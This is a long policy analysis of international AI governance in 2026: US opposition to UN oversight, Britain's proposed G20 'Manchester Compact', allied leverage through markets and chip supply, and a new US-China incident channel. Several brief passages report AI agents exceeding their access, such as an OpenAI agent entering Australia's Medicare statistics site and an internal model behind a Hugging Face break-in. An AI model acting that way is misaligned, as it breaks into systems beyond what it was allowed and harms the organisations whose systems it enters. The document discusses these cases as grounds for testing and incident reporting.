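In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. That September, the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is binding on its parties, but has not ratified it. In December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations listed as a signature event of the American presidency of the Council.

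None of this gave an international body authority over American companies. Biden's main controls were domestic. He ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The United States did not ask for a vote in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. A month later, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The American delegation also criticised the UN's role, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, including two Americans, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American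 diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

### The official position in 2026

Kratsios gave the fullest explanation in New Delhi that month, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from the technology. He wanted each country to adopt the best AI available, much of it American, and to govern it locally.

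On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and chip materials. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He argued for "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should measure its independence by what it can contribute to future breakthroughs and need not build every part of the technology itself.

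Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI at the General Assembly on 22 September, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also announced that the government would call the technology "super intelligence". Kratsios repeated the rejection almost word for word in the Security Council the next day. He added that countries must not let international dialogue drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. But Borenstein and Peltz report that he also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits.

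Kratsios objected to centralised control and to new global governance structures, but an agreement to warn other governments about dangerous incidents might need neither. The administration has discussed such an agreement with China.

### The race with China

Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). If AI brings lasting military and economic power, a rule that slows the leading country could do more harm than the accidents it prevents.

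A more careful version of this argument is that a treaty could restrain the United States more than China, because Chinese violations might stay secret for longer. If an American developer broke the treaty, the world would probably hear about it, since the country has a free press, independent courts and employees who can resign and talk to reporters. This is probably the strongest American argument against binding limits, because a careful government could easily evade today's methods of verification.

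It is a weaker argument against tests before release, which need not slow development much, and against incident reports, which would hardly delay anything. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and has to wait six weeks for tests before releasing each model. If it trains the next model in the meantime, its lead in released models falls once, to about four and a half months, and stays there. The rule would slow the developer more if it also delayed internal use, since developers use their newest models to help build the next ones.

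The race argument also depends on China refusing to cooperate. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Chinese leader Xi Jinping's attitude. China may be offering only words, but the United States cannot find out what China would accept without discussing the subject.

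### Who should decide

Kratsios describes international efforts on AI as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Voters can remove a president or senator who makes bad rules, but not the members of a UN committee. *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive account from the Lexington Institute, interpreted his 2025 speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy.

The UN could hardly impose AI rules on the United States. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in 2025 that regulation remains a matter for sovereign states, according to NBC News. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, and a treaty would bind it only if it joined. Joining would limit what it could do later, but every treaty does that, including the military alliances the United States has chosen to join.

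Kratsios's two alternatives also leave out agreements that require little of their members but are still useful. The United States is a party to the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, which does not let anyone else run its reactors. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complains that he did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with the help of AI. The United States cannot enforce its laws in a foreign laboratory, so it would depend on the laboratory's own government to act or at least give warning.

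American AI also affects other countries' sovereignty. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Those users abroad cannot vote for the Congress that would regulate the platforms. The Australian government also did not agree to let an OpenAI agent into its Medicare statistics website.

The administration's treatment of state AI laws weakens its argument for local control. Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local", but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have good reason to prefer one national rule to 50 state rules, and those that sell in 190 countries might prefer common international standards for the same reason.

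### Growth and the example of nuclear power

In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that countries could abandon AI out of fear, as he thought they had abandoned nuclear power before it could make them prosperous. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. When regulation delays a medicine or a cheap tutor, it harms the people who go without, though nobody can identify them.

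The history of nuclear power partly undercuts his argument. Rising costs had already cut American orders for reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but that accident and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against the industry. Although stricter safety rules can make a technology expensive, an accident can also make it unpopular for decades. A competitor's accident may therefore hurt an AI developer more than regulation would.

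Kratsios partly accepts this. He named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to the use of AI in the United States, and said that earning trust required policies to safeguard the public interest. He listed protections for children, free speech, intellectual property and workers, but none against loss of control or biological weapons. He preferred rules for particular uses and industries. Such rules work well for a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can test it. But no industry regulator is obviously responsible for a general-purpose agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems.

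The fees for testing would be small. Kratsios said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At the earlier illustrative price of $5 million each, a hundred independent evaluations would cost less than a thousandth of that. Delay and the loss of trade secrets are larger burdens, and companies could reasonably ask for deadlines and confidentiality in return for testing.

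### Distrust of the UN and of the warnings

The administration's distrust of the UN goes well beyond AI. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, about half of them connected with the UN. On AI, Kratsios accused forums such as the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and said obsession with risk increased the danger of tyrannical control. Authoritarian governments do have votes at the UN, and the cybercrime convention gives Americans who value free speech some reason to worry.

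Kratsios's criticism of the Global Dialogue was premature, since he made it five months before the first full session. When the Dialogue met in July, the first point of agreement its co-chairs recorded was that AI holds great promise. Guterres had also said, in the 2025 debate at which Kratsios spoke, that AI could strengthen prevention and protection if people used it responsibly, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* (2025). A government that thinks the UN is too gloomy about AI, or too friendly to censors, could take part and try to change that. But taking part might also give weak rules more authority, which is a legitimate reason to stay away.

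Trump also doubts the danger. He told the Assembly that people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying the same about AI. Experts have often predicted disasters that did not happen, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. A government that always acted on the most frightening forecast would do great harm.

But comparing warnings about AI to warnings about climate change is misleading. In 2018, the UN's climate scientists wrote that emissions had to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. They did not predict that everyone would die, though some politicians and campaigners turned their finding into a 12-year deadline for the planet. The case for AI incident reports is based on break-ins that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. Trump's own view also makes the risk hard to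 dismiss, because he expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and something that powerful could presumably do great harm.

### What Washington offers instead

The administration would rather rely on companies' promises than on new laws. It agreed on a voluntary code with AI developers in September 2026, and in December the developers promised an outside auditor and minimum oversight standards.

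A voluntary code can start quickly, and the government can revise it without a vote in Congress. It does not cover a company that declines to sign, and a foreign government has no right to complain if a signatory breaks it. Signing still carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons when developers agree. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an industry-led initiative to develop standards for AI agents. If companies around the world adopted those standards, the United States would have shaped the rules without a treaty.

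The United States offers other countries technology. The American AI Exports Program sells them chips, data centres and models, and several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, have new programmes to help poorer buyers pay. A National Champions Initiative is meant to fit local companies' products into American systems. A "Tech Prosperity Corps", modelled on the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. The United States also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with India that promises an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

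Critics sometimes underestimate this offer. Before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first among their priorities, and the United States has more computing power and money to offer than any UN fund. Countries can also support both approaches. Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. But a country that buys an American data centre still has to find out whether the models running in it are safe, and the export programme does not give it a say in what the developer tests before release.

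### Disagreement at home

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked developers to slow down and said he wanted independent evaluators to have complete access to their laboratories. Trump replied on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He named Amodei and said his administration had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

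The US government has already used some of its power over AI developers. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. These actions show that the government does not believe developers should always decide for themselves, so its disagreement with the UN is more about who should restrain them than about whether anyone should.

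Among the company heads, Altman and Musk support Amodei's call and Huang opposes it. Even those who addressed the Security Council asked mostly for standards and verification.

Congress has resisted the administration before. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Stan reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act.

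Public opinion also favours caution. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. They would not necessarily support a UN treaty, since people can want strict rules and still want Americans to write them. Most voters have probably never had to choose between strict rules and American ones.

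### What three bills would change abroad

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each could protect people abroad without an agreement with their governments.

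Abroad, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mainly give other governments an American regulator to deal with, one that had evaluated the models their citizens use, though those governments would still need permission to see the results. The act would not set binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get an American regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Companies usually sell the same model in many countries, so a refusal would probably keep it from customers in Kenya, for example, as well as in the United States. The regulator would in effect be deciding for people in both countries while having a duty only to Americans.

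The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice dangers in models used only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help a foreign victim such as the Australian government, if American courts applied the rule to damage abroad. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give a president something to offer China in a negotiation. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

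### What joining a treaty would require

Under the Constitution, a president may ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all 100 are present. Neither party has held 67 seats since 1967, so an AI treaty would need votes from both. The Senate can also leave a treaty waiting for years without voting on it.

The Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty, and it added 28 to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 1998, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection of an American site on grounds of national security, although the convention does not allow a government to refuse a challenge inspection. Congress would probably demand the same power for the president under an AI treaty with inspectors. It would also have to pass laws to bind private companies and pay for the work the treaty required, and inspectors might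 need a warrant if a company refused to admit them.

A president has easier ways to cooperate, but most of them are also easier to undo:

| Route | Approval needed | Binding on the United States? | What a later president could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Withdraw under the treaty's terms, though some lawyers think Congress should have a say |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house; in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Withdraw, but any law passed to carry it out stays until Congress repeals it |
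| The president's own agreement | None, but Congress must be told, and the subject must be within the president's powers | Yes | Withdraw under its terms |
| Political commitment | None | No | Ignore it |

A president could probably make an agreement without Congress to exchange incident warnings or have American and British agencies test models together, but licensing developers would require Congress to pass a law. Agreements made without Congress are also easier to leave. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and the country has since left it, rejoined and left again. Other governments may hesitate to accept costly limits in return for a promise that the next president could abandon.

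### Signs of a change

Votes would be better evidence of a change in the American position than speeches. If a state asks the General Assembly to open talks on Guterres's risk management framework, even an American abstention would be a change from the vote against the Panel in February 2026. Another test is whether the United States joins or objects to the common understandings of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Attendance alone would be weak evidence, since the administration also sent an adviser to Geneva.

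Lower-profile cooperation between agencies might come first. The Commerce Department could share its test results with other governments before a model's release, or require developers to warn foreign victims of an incident. The administration could take either step without calling it "governance", so it would not appear to be reversing its repeated rejection of the idea.

A new federal law would be a stronger sign. The United States has often been more willing to support international rules that resemble its own. In 1978, for example, it banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals, and it later helped lead the negotiations on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited those chemicals worldwide. If Congress required American developers to pass independent tests, the developers would have a commercial reason to want their foreign competitors to face the same requirement.

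The clearest sign of a change in the US position would be a president sending an AI treaty to the Senate. A president could send the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States has already signed. Trump is unlikely to do this, and his term runs until January 2029, more than a year after the UN decides on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue.

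## What are Britain and other US allies trying to achieve?

Britain and most other close allies of the United States want common tests for frontier AI, fast warning of incidents and outside checks on developers. They also want to stay on good terms with Washington, because American companies supply most of their AI chips, cloud services and frontier models, and American forces help defend them. Britain is seeking a political agreement in the G20, France has gathered governments and companies behind a declaration, and the EU relies mainly on its own law. As large customers, the allies can probably get developers to test models and report incidents, but they have much less power to make anyone slow down.

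### The Manchester Compact

Britain was asking for international rules before Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Earlier that month, then foreign secretary Yvette Cooper called for guardrails on AI development, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Burnham made the subject a priority in his first speech to the General Assembly, on 22 September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports.

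His new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council the next day that governments must make sure AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and prepare better for accidents. According to 谭, he added that countries will get the full benefits of AI only once oversight is in place. Trump's officials usually present safety rules as an obstacle to those benefits.

Burnham gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

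- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The government does not say whether the compact would be binding. The G20 cannot make law, so an ordinary G20 agreement would be a political promise, and a binding compact would need a separate treaty. No one has accepted the compact yet, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes it as only a proposal for which Burnham is seeking support.

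The guardrails also leave out the details that would make them enforceable. Developers should report incidents quickly, but the text sets no deadline and doesn't define an incident. It also doesn't specify who would choose the independent experts or what they could see. Burnham went a little further in person and suggested that the experts might be embedded in the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned him. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and these may fill some of the gaps.

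The fourth guardrail could cause the most trouble in negotiations. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate on getting their models to good actors and not make them available to bad ones. Developers can't control who gets an open-weight model once it is online. China's leading developers and France's Mistral AI release many of their models with open weights, so a strict reading of the guardrail would affect them more than the American companies that keep their best models private.

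A letter from the AI Security Institute, dated the day before the hearing, helps explain Burnham's urgency. Its leaders wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. They thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. A cyberattack on Britain's welfare department had just made the danger more concrete. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the increase may be due to victims recognising them more often.

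### Why the G20, and why before a law?

Britain is taking AI to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, even though Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, asked countries to renew the UN and praised it for eradicating smallpox. The chair can set the agenda, choose the working groups and write the first drafts, work that Britain would have to share with 192 other states at the UN. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, and an agreement there would need no new institution, which should make it easier for Trump to accept.

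Trump's first term provides a precedent. At the 2019 Osaka summit, Trump, Xi Jinping and the other G20 leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles drawn from ones the OECD had adopted the month before. The principles, which included robustness, security and accountability, were too general to be controversial, and the G20 did not check whether anyone followed them. The Manchester Compact would have to be much more specific to be worth a year's work.

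The G20's main disadvantage is that it works by consensus, so the United States could block any sentence. Membership is another problem, because most countries are represented only through the African Union or not at all. Trump has also kept South Africa, a full member that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, out of this year's meetings. Britain could invite South Africa back in 2027, along with guests from countries that do not build frontier AI.

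When asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham also indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would suit developers that sell in many countries, and the British government may fear that strict rules of its own would drive investment elsewhere or annoy the US government.

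The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission usually risk a lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution.

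Copyright also does little about models trained abroad. Breese recounts that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its British court claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright would have the same limit if an American agent attacked a British hospital. Britain needs a law that covers the models people use there, wherever they were trained.

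The target for the compact is the G20 summit in November 2027. If ministers waited until just after the summit to introduce a bill and Parliament took a year to pass it, British developers would have no new duties until late 2028. By then, on the Scientific Panel's figures, AI agents would be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times longer than they can now. Burnham accepts that governments may have to begin using safeguards before the summit, but his government has no timetable for a law.

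### What critics in Britain want

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the party has yet to introduce it. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, wants a new international safety agency and a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI.

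Other critics care more about harm that is already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the present law "patchy and confused" and says that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. No single body coordinates the regulators. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the work of existing regulators. As in the United States, no regulator is obviously responsible for a model that escapes during training.

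Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, criticised Burnham's diplomacy. He described the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call as Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason not to join them. He thought the government wanted to stay close to the United States partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Burnham replied that his plan would bring such initiatives together.

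Britain's later conduct suggests it did not object to most of the call. In November it signed the Paris Declaration, which covers much of the same content without the international institution. Britain may have wanted to avoid the institution, or to avoid a public disagreement with Trump in the week Burnham first met him.

At the hearing, Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with Burnham's principles. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but it does not commit any company to publish what an evaluator finds. Officials have threatened to legislate if developers do not give Britain full visibility of new models, and the threat would be more convincing if a bill were ready.

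Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the G20 to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs the support of both the United States and China. This condition is harder to meet than those Burnham's critics at home usually set. A British law could pass without either country, but the compact would change little if one of them refused it.

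### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's claim to lead on AI safety goes back to November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. He invited China despite objections in his own party, and China signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States. Sunak also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, and founded the institute that now advises Burnham.

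At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. One of the companies, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Each company could set its own level and judge whether its models had reached it.

France gave the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, a wider agenda than the first two, including jobs, energy use and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance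 and did not deal well enough with national security.

Both British objections were reasonable, because the statement was vague. But Britain refused it for being too weak on the same day that the United States refused it for being too restrictive, so Britain looked as if it was following its ally. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security. Many people at the time took this as a concession to Washington too.

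India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in 2027. Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while attention to catastrophic risk declined. Burnham's compact is partly an attempt to return to catastrophic risk, the subject of the first summit.

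### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes have kept up the technical work between summits. Their network formed in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China isn't a member.

The institutes have run joint tests to find out whether different laboratories get the same result from the same model. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English. The British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. This kind of work has to come before any agreement to accept one another's tests, because two evaluators can ask a model the same question and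 score the answer differently.

The network continued after the change of US president. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. American officials could discuss measurement without seeming to endorse global governance. The Manchester Compact could give the network a task, such as running the independent checks, but most members can test a model only if its developer agrees.

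Burnham has offered the British institute's help to other countries. His government's latest budget put £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gives no separate figure for testing.

### How the other allies compare

The allies share most of Burnham's aims but differ in how far they are willing to regulate and what they would risk.

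| Ally | On the first Finnish and Norwegian list? | What it wants | Main dependence on the US | What it can offer or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, through the European Commission; eight of 27 members signed too | Binding rules for models sold in the EU | Chips, cloud services, most frontier models; NATO for most members | A large market, the AI Act, ASML |
| France | No | Common rules within the UN; the Paris Declaration | Chips and cloud services; less for defence | Mistral AI, a Security Council veto |
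| Canada | Yes | Shared tests and incident reports | Chips, cloud services, air defence, most of its exports | Researchers, Cohere, a testing institute |
| Japan | No | Voluntary codes that work across borders | Chips, cloud services, models, military protection | Chipmaking materials and machines |
| South Korea | No | Safety rules that do not hold back its own industry | AI processors, military protection | Memory chips, its own AI law |
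| Australia | Yes | Prompt notice of incidents that affect it | Chips, cloud services, models, submarines | A market, a testing institute |

In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to soften the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French AI developer Mistral, but it now asks for a global governance mechanism. France can disagree with Washington at less risk than most allies because it has its own nuclear weapons and a domestic developer of advanced models, though Mistral still trains its models on American-designed chips.

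Canada signed the call and the Paris Declaration, although its own AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Canada is more exposed to American pressure than any other country in the table because about three quarters of its exports go to the United States and the two countries run their air defences jointly.

Japan prefers codes of conduct. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code for developers, and the OECD later collected companies' reports on how they follow it. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no fines. Consistent with this record, Japan signed the Paris Declaration but not the Finnish and Norwegian call, which proposes an institution.

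South Korea held the Seoul summit and will co-chair the next Global Dialogue. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The maximum fine is about $20,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The country relies on roughly 28,500 American troops to help deter North Korea, and on Nvidia for most of the processors in its planned data centres.

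Australia has the clearest grievance because the OpenAI agent accessed its Medicare statistics site. Yet in December 2025 its government had set aside a plan for mandatory guardrails and chosen to rely on existing laws. Australia is buying nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, and an Amazon subsidiary is building a top-secret cloud for its intelligence agencies. These ties would make it hard for Australia to threaten to exclude American AI companies.

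### What influence do the allies have?

The EU's market is the allies' best means of influence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would be $1.5 billion, and leaving the EU market would cost it $10 billion a year in sales. A $5 million test would cost far less than either. Customers outside the EU would also benefit from the test.

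This works less well for a burdensome rule. If the EU required a six-month delay, the developer could release the model elsewhere first. In 2024, Apple postponed its AI features in the EU, and Meta withheld a new model, citing European rules. The Act also mainly applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a laboratory in California uses only for its own research.

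The allies would have more influence together. The combined economies of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia are slightly larger than the American economy. If all six required the same tests for models their governments buy, few developers would want to fail those tests. But Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. An ally that expects to face tariffs alone may wait for the others to act first.

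Britain's expertise in testing AI models is a less visible source of influence. A developer may welcome a British evaluator that can find dangerous flaws its own staff missed, and the evaluator then learns things about the model that few other governments know. But the developer can end voluntary access at any time, so an institute that depends on it has a reason not to be too critical. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

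The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could in theory stop the growth of frontier AI by refusing to export them, but a threat to do so would be hard to believe. Machines already in factories would keep running for years, Taiwan and South Korea would be among the first harmed, and the United States makes important parts of the machines and could retaliate. So far the Dutch have used export controls mostly to keep advanced machines from China, as Washington asked.

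Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in advanced chipmaking, and two Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. As with the Dutch, a boycott would hurt these countries' own exporters first. They could use their position better by sharing information. ASML sold only 44 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024, so governments that tracked them would know every factory able to make the best AI chips.

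### Can Britain be an honest broker?

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham bases the claim on Britain's relations with the United States, the EU and China, and on its expertise, including that of the AI Security Institute. Britain's expertise is a good basis for the claim. Few governments know as much about frontier models, so Britain's standards will be taken seriously.

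Britain is not neutral between Washington and Beijing. It shares intelligence with the United States, leases the missiles for its nuclear submarines from the American stockpile, and is helping to build Australia's submarines. In the speech offering Britain as an honest broker, Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). That morning, the Prime Minister's Office had announced his AI diplomacy alongside the firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a test result given to London would reach American intelligence.

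However, a broker does not have to be neutral. Harold Macmillan's government was just as close to the United States when it pressed President Kennedy to keep negotiating on nuclear tests, and Britain became one of the three original parties to the 1963 treaty that banned most of them. Macmillan was useful partly because Washington listened to him. But the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want the treaty, and Britain was also giving something up, because it had its own bombs to test.

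Britain's dependence on the United States may be a bigger problem than their friendship. In December 2025, the American government suspended a technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade disputes, and it could put similar pressure on the compact. Before meeting Trump, Burnham told reporters he would assure him that Britain would take a measured approach, and he has adopted Trump's word "guardrails". This is sensible diplomacy if it gets the United States to accept outside checks, but not if it leads Britain to drop them.

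Britain is therefore a more credible broker between the United States and its other allies, all of whom trust it to some degree, than between the United States and China. It could improve its chances with China by asking a country such as Singapore to co-chair the work on standards, and by inviting Chinese experts to comment on the institute's proposals before G20 governments negotiate them. It could also offer to test Chinese and American models on the same terms and publish the results in the same form. If Britain agrees the text with Washington before showing it to other governments, China will have good reason to treat the compact as an American proposal.

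## What can the United States and China agree on?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not announced what counts as an incident, who would call whom, or how fast. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record, mainly because Chinese officials often did not answer in a crisis. The two countries could still agree on warnings, and perhaps on tests for a few dangers, because both would gain from these even while they compete. They are much less likely to agree on limits to how fast either develops AI.

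### The agreement in Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing. In September, economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

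China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden's officials had already met Chinese counterparts to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that dialogue never had a second session.

The two governments published the result on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly the same. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House says the next exchange will take place "by" November, while the Chinese government says "in" November.

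The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". The difference is harmless while Trump uses the two terms to mean the same thing. But if American officials later took "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable systems, China might report incidents that the United States would not.

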